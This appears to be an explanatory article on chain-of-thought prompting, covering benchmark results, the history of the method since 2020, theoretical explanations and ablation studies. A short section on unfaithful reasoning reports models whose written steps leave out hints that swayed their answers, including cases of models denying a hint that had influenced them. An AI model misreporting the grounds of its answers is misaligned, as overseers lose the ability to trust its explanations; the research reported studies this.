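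| 2 examples with steps | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| 8 examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 examples with steps, each starting with the phrase | 92.8% | 51.5% |

Increasing the number of standard examples from two to eight did not improve accuracy. "Let's think step by step" beat eight standard examples by 45 percentage points on MultiArith and 25 on GSM8K, where it did about as well as two examples with reasoning steps. Eight examples with reasoning steps were still clearly better on both datasets. On GSM8K, the phrase also beat Cobbe and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3, but not their version with a verifier.

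Wei and colleagues report 46.9% for the GSM8K result listed here as 48.7%, a gap of about 24 problems out of 1,319. Both teams used the same model and the same eight examples. Kojima and colleagues shuffled the examples, and the two teams may have extracted the final answers differently, so a small difference is not surprising.

Unlike the phrase "Let's think step by step", worked examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from CommonsenseQA in front of MultiArith problems, text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%, far below its score with the phrase. With the same examples on AQuA, it scored 31.9%, close to the 33.5% it scored with the phrase. CommonsenseQA and AQuA are both multiple-choice, while MultiArith requires a number, so the model seems to have picked up the form of the answer from the examples more than any way of reasoning.

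### Sixteen phrasings

The team also tested sixteen openings on MultiArith. Nine encourage reasoning, four mislead, and three are unrelated to the question. The last column shows the model's answer to the problem about Megan's candy, whose correct answer is 2.

| Opening | Accuracy | Megan's candy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | 2 |
| "First," | 77.3% | 2 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% | 2 |
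| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% | 2 |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | 70.8% | 2 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% | 2 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% | 16 |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | 55.7% | 2 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% | 2 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% | 8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% | 4 |
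| "Let's count the number of "a" in the question." | 16.7% | 11 |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% | 8 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% | 2 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% | 2 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% | 8 |
| No opening | 17.7% | 3 |

The single word "First," did almost as well as the best phrase. It is not an instruction to reason, but it is hard to begin a sentence with "First," and go straight to the answer. "Let's think" left the model with a sentence to finish. On Megan's problem, it continued "about this in terms of days" and turned 16 pieces of candy into 16 days. After "The answer is after the proof", the model wrote two equations without explanation, which were enough for this easy problem but perhaps not for others.

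The misleading and irrelevant openings scored about the same as no opening or worse, so not just any extra text before the answer helps. Two of that group's correct answers to Megan's problem were also luck. The model wrote that the candy would last 2.2 days after the remark about the restaurant, and 2.75 days after "Abrakadabra!" Both times it then gave 2 as the final answer, and the program marked it right.

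The nine phrases that encouraged the model to reason before answering scored from 45.7% to 78.7%, with an average of 67%. All nine were a large improvement on the 17.7% from the bare question. A tester who tried only the worst of them would have found a large gain but reported a figure 33 points below the best phrase's score, with no sign that a better phrase existed. A tester who asked only the bare question would have been 61 points below it.

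A score from one prompt is therefore a loose lower bound on what the model can do. Trying more phrases tightens the bound, but it is hard to guess beforehand which will work. Few people would expect "Let's think" to score 21 points lower than "Let's think step by step". A smaller problem is that the best of many phrases may have scored highest partly by luck. With 600 problems, gaps of a few points between phrases mean little.

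### Errors in the written steps

Kojima and colleagues read a sample of text-davinci-002's solutions on two of the sets. On MultiArith, they compared 50 wrong solutions written after the phrase with all 42 wrong solutions written after eight worked examples.

| Fault | After the phrase (of 50) | After worked examples (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 4 | 11 |
| Wrong number in an equation | 2 | 1 |
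| One step missing | 3 | 3 |
| One unnecessary step | 5 | 1 |
| More complicated fault of logic | 20 | 15 |
| Mistake of common sense | 5 | 10 |
| Mistake of fact | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 1 |

A typical error with the phrase was to reach the correct answer and then keep calculating. In one problem, adult meals cost 5 dollars, children eat free, and a group of 15 includes 8 children. The model worked out that the 7 adults pay 35 dollars, then added the 8 children and answered 43. In another, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride. The model found that the ride cost 81 dollars, then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for the tickets. Unlike worked examples, the phrase doesn't show the model where to stop.

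The worked examples encouraged the model to put several operations on one line, and it often got such lines wrong. In one problem, Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums with 6 songs each. After the worked examples, the model wrote that 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 24, but after "Let's think step by step" it calculated 12 and 18 separately and added them to get 30.

The "other" group includes solutions in which the model only restated the question, and at least one that reached the 128-token limit. In that case, the problem asks how much Wendy makes if she sells all but 3 of 9 chocolate bars at 3 dollars each. The model was cut off in mid-sentence while setting up an algebraic variable, but it still had to give a number, and it gave 12 instead of 18. A longer limit might have prevented the error.

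Some of the commonsense mistakes are debatable. In one problem, Jerry can carry 8 trays at a time and has to collect 9 from one table and 7 from another. The model answered three trips, two for the first table and one for the second. The official answer is two, because he can combine trays from both tables, but a waiter might well collect from each table separately.

On CommonsenseQA, the team read 50 wrong and 50 correct solutions. Of the wrong ones, 31 contained a commonsense error, 14 a logical one, and none a factual one. Many of the wrong solutions were still quite sensible. Asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house". The official answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly.

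Of the 50 correct solutions, 11 had faulty reasoning, mostly because the model did not narrow its answer to one option. When asked what would satisfy someone's curiosity, it gave a reason for each of the five options and concluded that the answer was "A, B, C, D, or E". The program took the first letter, which happened to be right. The CommonsenseQA score with the phrase is therefore somewhat too high, and it was already lower than the score without the phrase.

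### Automatic searches for a better phrase

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Later in 2022, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues searched for such phrases using text-davinci-002 in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They collected solutions that the model had written after "Let's think step by step" and threw out those with wrong answers. Then they had a language model propose many other openings beginning with "Let's" and kept the one that made the correct solutions most probable.

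The best prompt found by the search began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added that the point was to be sure of the answer. On MultiArith it scored 82.0%, compared with 78.7% for "Let's think step by step", which is about 20 more problems solved. On GSM8K it scored 43.0%, compared with 40.7%, or about 30 more problems. The small gain is unsurprising because the search selected for openings that led to the kind of solution "Let's think step by step" already produced.

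*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader search called OPRO. One model receives a list of the 20 best phrases so far with their scores, plus three sample problems, and writes eight new phrases. A second model is tested with each new phrase on 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, and the scores go back into the list. The team ran this for up to 200 rounds and then tested the best phrases on the full GSM8K test set. The table shows the results for two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison. Unlike PaLM 2-L, text-bison had further training to follow instructions.

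| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| The phrase that Zhou and colleagues found | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Best phrase from the search | 80.2% | 68.5% |

For PaLM 2-L the best phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The deep breath probably isn't important, because "Break this down." scored 79.9%, only four problems fewer. Yang and colleagues picked the top phrases by their test scores, which slightly overstates the search's gains but doesn't explain a difference of eight points. The phrases also beat the older ones on MultiArith and AQuA, which the search had not used.

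The phrase from Zhou and colleagues scored slightly higher than "Let's think step by step." on the model they had searched with, but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. Phrases with similar meanings can also score very differently. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. Scores varied much less on text-bison, which suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes it less sensitive to exact wording, though with only two models this is a guess.

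An automatic search can also find a worse prompt than "Let's think step by step". *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the method of Yang and colleagues on GSM8K with five other models. The search beat the phrase on Gemini-Pro (76.9% against 71.3%) and LLaMa-2-7b (29.8% against 24.3%), but did worse on Mistral 7B, LLaMa-2-13b and LLaMa-2-70b. On LLaMa-2-70b, it chose "The correlation is present", which scored 28.0% against 39.4% for the phrase. The phrase is therefore worth testing alongside the results of any such search.

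## What happened between June 2020 and January 2022

Some GPT-3 users, most of them playing a game, were getting it to work through problems in steps nearly two years before Kojima and colleagues published the prompt "Let's think step by step". In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies software for thinking, cites GPT-3 as a case where people learned a year and a half late that a released model was much more capable than they had thought. He counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) and the paper by Wei and colleagues (January 2022), though the gap is closer to 20.

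### Players of AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020, the game's most powerful setting, Dragon, ran on a version of GPT-3 that Latitude had fine-tuned on adventure text, so players could use GPT-3 without applying to OpenAI for access.

The fullest account of these findings is *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was among the first outsiders to get access from OpenAI. According to Gwern, players and early API users noticed in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but could solve them in a fictional conversation if the player got a character to work through them step by step.

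The "inner monologue (AI)" directory on Gwern's website lists three anonymous items from 2020 from the video-game board of the forum 4chan. One, according to its title, shows users discovering the method by talking to Holo, a wolf deity from a series of Japanese novels. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory also lists two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid. In one, kleptid reports that teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another, like a loop in a computer program, "also seems to work". On Hacker News, a user called blixt found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

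These reports come from several sites and the tweets have exact dates, so they are good evidence that people used the method in the summer of 2020. The month of the 4chan posts is less certain, because the directory gives only the year and the July date comes from Gwern's account. None of the reports shows how often the method worked. A player could ask the game to rewrite a bad reply, supply part of the reasoning, and post only the best conversation.

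Alex Reisner's Atlantic article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI ‘Reasoning’* brought the story to a wide audience in April 2026. Reisner claims that the AI industry is copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. The surviving posts support the date, but the evidence for copying is much weaker. Gwern writes that several academic groups "rediscovered" the method, and researchers were already training models on worked solutions in 2017.

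### An attempt to add up a list

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes an experiment in enough detail to judge. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. He first asked GPT-3 how to do this in two steps. It explained the first step badly but recovered after more prompting.

Robertson then ran two conversations. In one, GPT-3 picked out the first number in the list, and in the other it kept the running total. GPT-3 got small additions right but made mistakes on larger ones, and in one full run he had to ask again twice because the reply contained no answer. He said the idea was not original but believed he was the first to implement it.

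A reader who pasted the opening question into the game got a much worse reply, which began by counting the items in the list. Robertson answered that the reader had given up too soon and should have kept teaching the model. The reply may have been worse simply because it didn't come from GPT-3. Some players concluded that summer that an older, weaker model wrote the first reply in a custom game, and that GPT-3 took over only afterwards.

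Another reader pointed out that in demonstrations like this, a person can solve much of the problem for the model through the prompt. Robertson chose the two steps, passed numbers between the conversations and noticed the failures. Wei and colleagues later avoided this by fixing the examples in advance and having the model answer each question once, without help.

### Latitude's "reason" line

In early 2021, the makers of the game described something much closer to chain-of-thought prompting. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021) first shows the normal way to write examples for GPT-3, with one line for the input and one for the output. It then adds a line labelled "reason" between them, so the model has to write a reason for the new input before it gives an output. Wei and colleagues published the same three-part layout about a year later.

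Latitude used chain-of-thought prompting for bots that judged a player's moves. One of them, SantaBot, commented on whether a move had spread Christmas spirit and then scored it. The company wrote that it had not been obvious beforehand that the comments would improve performance. It also noticed that larger models such as davinci could follow more steps than smaller ones such as curie, which fits what Wei and colleagues later measured.

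The idea grew out of ANLI and Word in Context, two tests in the GPT-3 paper. ANLI scores had hardly risen with model size. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Brown and colleagues had found GPT-3 no better than chance on Word in Context. In the summer of 2020, a Latitude researcher found that GPT-3 beat chance on such problems if it first rephrased the input.

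Latitude's post gives no scores, but in 2020 a developer named Matt Brockman posted a prompt for Word in Context on a wiki about GPT-3 and reported a score of 69%, where guessing would score 50%. This may be the same work that Latitude describes. The score is for the development set, the part of a test that researchers use while adjusting their method, so it may be somewhat too high.

Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, wrote that people had believed since the GPT-3 paper that davinci could not do the Word in Context task. He tested all the davinci models then available, and every one, including the original, scored at least 60%.

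### Training on worked solutions, and scratchpads

The idea that a model does better if it writes out its working is older than GPT-3. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced AQuA, a set of about 100,000 algebra questions with written solutions, which Wei and colleagues later used. Ling's team trained a model to produce the solution as well as the answer. The model learned this from many examples, whereas the players of 2020 had changed only the prompt.

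Cobbe and colleagues (October 2021) also trained GPT-3 on written solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems when they fine-tuned it to write full solutions, but only 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give just the final answer. OpenAI had therefore measured a fourfold gain from written steps in a fine-tuned model three months before the paper by Wei and colleagues.

Prompting for reasoning without training entered the academic literature in February 2021 with *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. They proposed the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but did not measure its effect across a range of tasks. Kojima and colleagues later tested it on MultiArith, where text-davinci-002 scored 72.2%. Reynolds and McDonell only had access to earlier models, so that score doesn't show how large the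 effect was in early 2021.

The closest forerunner, *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, came out at the end of November 2021. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. To add 48 and 76, a model would write that 8 + 6 is 14, put down 4 and carry 1, then write that 4 + 7 + 1 is 12, and then answer 124. The researchers tried this on long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what a computer program would do, using models with between 2 million and 137 billion parameters.

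Most of these experiments involved fine-tuning, but some used only a few examples in the prompt. On polynomials, examples with a scratchpad worked clearly better than examples with bare answers, though fine-tuning with scratchpads did better still. This was nearly the same as few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, except that the steps were in a formal notation rather than ordinary sentences, and the experimenters could write down an exact procedure for each task. Two months later, Wei and colleagues showed that loosely worded steps also worked, on problems where the model has to work out what to calculate.

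### First use, first publication and first measurement

Who was first depends on the criterion used. Gwern's account and the surviving posts establish the first known use, and the later rows of the table are based on published documents.

| Event | Date | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known use of steps to get better answers from GPT-3 | July 2020 | players of AI Dungeon and early API users | firm for the summer, less so for the exact month |
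| First known score on a standard test | 2020 | Brockman, 69% on Word in Context | one test, development set |
| First known description of examples with a reason before the answer | early 2021 | Latitude | a company's blog post, no scores |
| First academic paper to propose a step-by-step phrase | February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | published, not measured across tasks |
| First systematic measurement on computation | November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | several tasks, mostly with fine-tuning |
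| First systematic measurement on word problems, common sense and symbols | January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | many tasks, prompting alone |

An earlier use may still turn up, since much of the early discussion took place in private chats and on forums that delete old threads. The dates in the last three rows are unlikely to change.

### Why it took so long

Of the possible explanations for the delay, a lack of suitable tests is the easiest to reject, because some already existed when GPT-3 was released. GSM8K, released in October 2021, made GPT-3's weakness at long word problems easy to see, but MultiArith dates from 2015 and AQuA from 2017. Worked examples helped text-davinci-002 even more on MultiArith than on GSM8K. Nye and colleagues also did their work on polynomials without GSM8K.

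Cost does not explain much of the delay either. OpenAI charged by the token, so a long answer cost more than a single number. But Kojima and colleagues allowed only 128 tokens for the reasoning, or about 90 words. Brown and colleagues had often put dozens of examples into a single prompt, and Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions for every test problem. Laboratories that could run experiments like these could have afforded a few more sentences per answer.

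Cost mattered to Latitude because it wanted to run its bots for many players. It had one bot judge several things in a single reply, since separate calls to the model were slower and more expensive, and it ran that bot on a model about the size of curie. Even so, the bot still wrote its line of analysis before the results.

Restricted access explains the delay better, at least for people outside the large companies. Kojima and colleagues published their GPT-3 results in May 2022, six months after OpenAI dropped its waiting list, which is consistent with this explanation. The paper by Wei and colleagues came out only two months after the change, but it fits less well because its first version relied mainly on LaMDA, which Google had in-house. OpenAI's own researchers had unrestricted use of GPT-3 throughout and did not publish the method either.

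Access to GPT-3 mattered so much because there were almost no other models large enough to try the method on. Small models gained nothing from writing out reasoning steps, so a university group that tried the idea on an open model would have seen no gain and moved on. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved with the method, so Gwern's threshold of more than 80 billion parameters is too high as a general rule, but few groups in 2020 had a model of even 62 billion.

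The models also account for some of the delay. The headline results are for text-davinci-002, a further-trained model that did not exist in 2020, so nobody could have measured those gains in the summer of 2020.

Researchers who had a large model were used to prompts whose examples gave answers without reasoning. Later papers copied this format from the GPT-3 paper, and Latitude called it the normal way to write examples.

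Early signs suggested that the input format was hurting GPT-3's performance. Gwern's page *GPT 3* reports that the model's arithmetic improved greatly when the numbers contained commas, because of how it splits digits into tokens. The page also describes Reynolds and McDonell's finding that, in French-to-English translation, the GPT-3 paper's ten-example prompt did worse than a prompt with only the labels "French:" and "English:" and no examples. Gwern's explanation is that the model treated the examples as a story to continue.

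On 17 July 2020, the same day as kleptid's posts, Gwern (2020) tweeted the general lesson: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. OpenAI's paper had come out seven weeks earlier. Researchers with access to a large model could have tested this advice on MultiArith that summer, but the first published test of worked examples on that benchmark came a year and a half later.

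## Why writing out the steps raises accuracy

GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and makes one pass through them for each token it produces, however hard that token is to compute. When the model writes out its steps, each step becomes part of the text it processes on later passes. The main computational explanation of why chain-of-thought prompting works is that the written steps act as working memory, which lets the model do more calculations in sequence than its layers would otherwise allow.

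### Steps as working memory

In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network then calculates with it. One layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another in sequence.

Suppose a model has to square 5, divide by 23 and keep the remainder, then do the same to the result, seven times in all. This gives 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12 and 6. Each number depends on the one before, so a model that has to answer "6" straight away must fit all seven squarings into its layers. A model that writes down each result only has to do one squaring at a time, because the previous result is already in the text. Written out this way, a thousand squarings would take more tokens but no more layers.

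Li, Liu and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including chains of squarings like this one. Some transformers learned to answer directly, and others learned to write every intermediate result first. On the three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, writing the intermediate results greatly raised accuracy when the transformer had few layers. Transformers that wrote them needed only one layer to do the squarings.

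Training on intermediate results also gives a model more information to learn from, which might have explained the gain. To check, Li and colleagues trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate results without getting them back as input. These did better than transformers trained on answers alone, but on the three serial tasks they did worse than transformers that wrote the results into the text. On one of those tasks, combining a series of reorderings of five objects, accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing.

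### What the theorems prove

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a result about arithmetic expressions such as (2 + 3) × 4 − 6, using remainders after division by a fixed prime so that every number is a single token.

- **Answering directly:** Choose any number of layers, and let the model's width (how many numbers it holds for each token) grow as any polynomial function of the expression's length. At some length, no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression correctly, whatever its parameters.
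- **Writing the steps:** Five layers and a fixed width are enough for expressions of any length. Each line does one operation and copies the rest, so the example becomes 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14.

The proof that transformers can't evaluate arbitrarily long arithmetic expressions without a chain of thought treats the transformer as an electronic circuit. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth, but evaluating arithmetic expressions needs circuits that get deeper as the expressions get longer. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, meaning that fixed-depth circuits can't solve some problems that slowly deepening ones can. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought in the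 fixed-depth class.

Li and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which shows how a transformer can imitate any logic circuit by writing one token per gate. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs from the text, a small feed-forward network computes the output, and the model writes it as a token that later gates can use as input. A circuit with a thousand gates therefore takes about a thousand tokens, however deep it is.

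The length of the chain of thought matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a somewhat idealised transformer can do when the number of tokens it writes grows at different rates with the length of the question.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve |
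| About log n | Hardly more, and they found no concrete reasoning problem where this many steps would help |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of a state |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems only partly explain the GPT-3 results, because they concern problems that grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. Ninety-six layers should be more than enough for that many steps, yet GPT-3 got only 21.3% of sums with two one-digit operations right when it had to answer at once. LaMDA also scored no better than chance on the coin test without writing out steps, even though tracking whether a coin is heads up amounts to checking whether the number of flips is even, which Li and colleagues class as easy to do in parallel.

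The models probably failed many of these questions because training on ordinary text had not taught them to do several operations within their layers, even where the layers could have done so. Training had taught them single operations much better, and writing out the steps let them do these one at a time.

This would also explain why writing out steps hurts small models. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a four-step problem right about 66% of the time. At 50% per step, it gets about 6% right. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and attributed 20 to misunderstanding and 18 to a missing step. The 540-billion-parameter model avoided many of these errors. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the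 wire's length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

### Dots, bare equations and late steps

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations by changing what the examples contained, a method called ablation. They used the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. These figures are from the first version of the paper and differ from those in the final version by at most half a point.

| What the examples showed | MultiArith | GSM8K |
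|---|---|---|
| Answer only (standard prompting) | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| The answer, then the steps | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| The steps, then the answer | 45.0% | 14.8% |

The equation test rules out the idea that the steps help only because they make the model write down an equation. On these two benchmarks, the model couldn't turn the story into an equation in one step. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20 minutes. With equation-only examples, LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model also got the arithmetic wrong. With full steps, it calculated 5 points for the second period and then 9 in total.

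Equations helped on easier problems. On ASDiv, they raised accuracy from 40.1% to 45.9%, almost as much as full steps (46.6%). An equation is a written step, and a short problem may need no others.

Writing dots before the answer gave LaMDA extra tokens to process, as many as the equation had characters. The dots made no difference to accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Li and colleagues point out that this fits the view that written steps serve as working memory, because a dot carries no intermediate result for later tokens to use. Dots might still help a model trained to use them, which LaMDA was not.

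Putting the steps after the answer tests whether worked examples help simply by reminding the model of relevant mathematics. The prompt contained the same sentences as before, but the model had to answer before writing any steps of its own, and the gain disappeared. The same happened on the coin test, which doesn't involve arithmetic. Accuracy was 99.6% with steps before the answer, 50.2% with steps after it, and 50.7% with dots in place of steps.

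The steps may still help with questions that depend on knowledge by supplying relevant facts. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes two related theories. In one, the steps add useful information to the text. In the other, they connect the question to the answer through intermediate ideas that were linked in the training text. Both theories are consistent with the ablation because they require the steps to come before the answer.

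Wei and colleagues ran all of these ablations on LaMDA, except for one robot planning test, which used PaLM. They did not repeat them on GPT-3 because queries were limited and expensive.

### Examples with invalid reasoning

If the steps matter so much, examples with invalid reasoning should make the method fail. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on text-davinci-002 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid version, the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 does not come from the problem, and only the final answer matches the correct solution.

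The team rewrote every example in this way and tested the model on 800 GSM8K problems. They also tried examples that kept the correct reasoning but shuffled its parts or replaced them with material from elsewhere.

| What the examples showed | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.4% |
| Correct steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Numbers and equations in the wrong order | 35.8% |
| Wording taken from a different problem | 32.8% |
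| Numbers that are not in the question | 27.5% |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8% |
| Numbers and wording both in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Numbers and wording both unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Prompts with invalid steps kept about 73% of the gain that correct steps gave over standard prompting. Wang and colleagues report over 80%, but that is a share of the total score, which includes the 15.4% the model could get without steps. Correct steps still did better on 134 of the 196 problems where the two prompts led to different outcomes.

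The model's output after the invalid examples looked much like its output after the correct ones. When its answer was right, its reasoning was almost always sound, and it made the same types of mistakes as it had with correct examples. It picked up the layout from the examples, and the logic apparently came from its training.

The model also picked up from the examples what to write about. In the prompt with the worst result in the table, the question about Leah's chocolates came with a solution about Patricia's hair that used different numbers. Given examples like this, the model drifted away from the question in 15 of the 20 solutions the team read, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs. This prompt did worse than giving no steps at all.

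The two sets of experiments are consistent if the gain depends mainly on the steps the model writes, not on whether the steps in the examples are correct. Wei and colleagues changed the examples in ways that also stopped the model from writing useful steps before its answer, and the gain vanished. Wang and colleagues put flawed reasoning in the examples, but the model still wrote useful steps and kept most of the gain. The two teams used different models, though, and a weaker model might depend more on correct examples. Wang and colleagues found slight evidence for this, since Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on worked solutions, was hardly affected by any of their changes.

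*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) proposes that the prompt merely constrains the model to imitate reasoning patterns from its training text. The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with this, provided the model is imitating its training text and not the examples in the prompt. The theory would matter most for problems unlike anything in training, where it predicts that the method will generalise poorly.

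### Mostly mathematics and logic

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) found that writing out the steps gave large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones on other types of question. The paper combined published results and also compared zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, using 14 models on 20 datasets.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects, writing out the steps made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which is a crude marker for calculation.

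Sprague and colleagues found that much of the gain comes from carrying out formal operations more accurately, though the models still did worse than a symbolic solver, a program that performs such operations exactly. The working-memory account would predict a gain of this kind. Recalling which of five places is the most likely place to find a toy car takes no chain of dependent calculations, so writing out steps helps little. This fits the 2022 GPT-3 results, in which steps lowered text-davinci-002's score on CommonsenseQA.

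Wei and colleagues suggested that the method helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and accuracy with standard prompting hardly rises with model size. The later study adds that the type of step matters. PaLM's gain of nine points on StrategyQA, which asks about general knowledge, is an exception.

### Steps that leave out the real cause

Even when steps improve accuracy, they may not give the real reason for an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints at a particular answer to prompts. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the hints shifted the models' answers considerably, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning. Later researchers found cases where models trained for reasoning wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though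 one had influenced their answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly.

This is consistent with the ablations. On a hard word problem, a model that can't find the answer directly has to use its written steps, and LaMDA's accuracy fell sharply when the steps came after the answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model may already favour an option before it writes anything, and the steps can then justify that choice instead of producing it. The steps are therefore probably more trustworthy as an explanation when the model needs them to reach the answer.

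### Was the skill already in the model?

Wang and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly elicit reasoning skills that the models had gained in training. Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this more directly in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They gave models the question alone and changed only how the software picked the first token of the answer.

Under greedy decoding, a model answers immediately if its most probable first token is a number. A less probable token, such as "The" or "We", might begin a sentence that works through the problem. Wang and Zhou therefore had the model continue from each of several likely first tokens, and in some of the continuations it wrote out steps without being prompted to. The model also tended to give its final answer a higher probability relative to the alternatives when steps came before it. Wang and Zhou used this difference to choose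 among the continuations without knowing the right answer.

Changing the first token raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, according to *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025). Yang and colleagues had raised the same model's accuracy from 34.0% to 71.8% with the phrase "Let's think step by step". The set-ups differ, but changing the first token seems to have produced most of the gain that the phrase did.

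*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way to sample from the "power distribution" of a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or solve problems. This distribution is made by raising the probability that the model gives each complete answer to a power, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If one answer is twice as probable as another, squaring makes it four times as probable. This differs from favouring likely tokens one at a time, because an answer can start with an unlikely word and still be likely as a whole.

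Calculating this for every possible answer is impossible, so the software approximates it by repeatedly proposing changes to an answer and using the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep them. In the reported tests, the resulting answers were about as accurate as, and sometimes more accurate than, those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. The procedure needed no training, special prompt or answer key, but it needed much more computation per question. Later papers have refined the procedure. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for instance, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

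*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, gives weaker evidence. Longer worked examples generally improved scores on a set of 500 competition problems, but on harder problems examples could limit how long the model reasoned. The developers therefore dropped the examples and used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Two other companies' base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, also solved difficult problems this way, even where correct attempts were rare.

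Pass@k scores need careful interpretation because someone has to know the correct answer to pick out the successful attempt, and because lucky guesses count as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 3% of the time. A score well above that is evidence that the model can produce a solution, but not that a user without the answer key could get one reliably.

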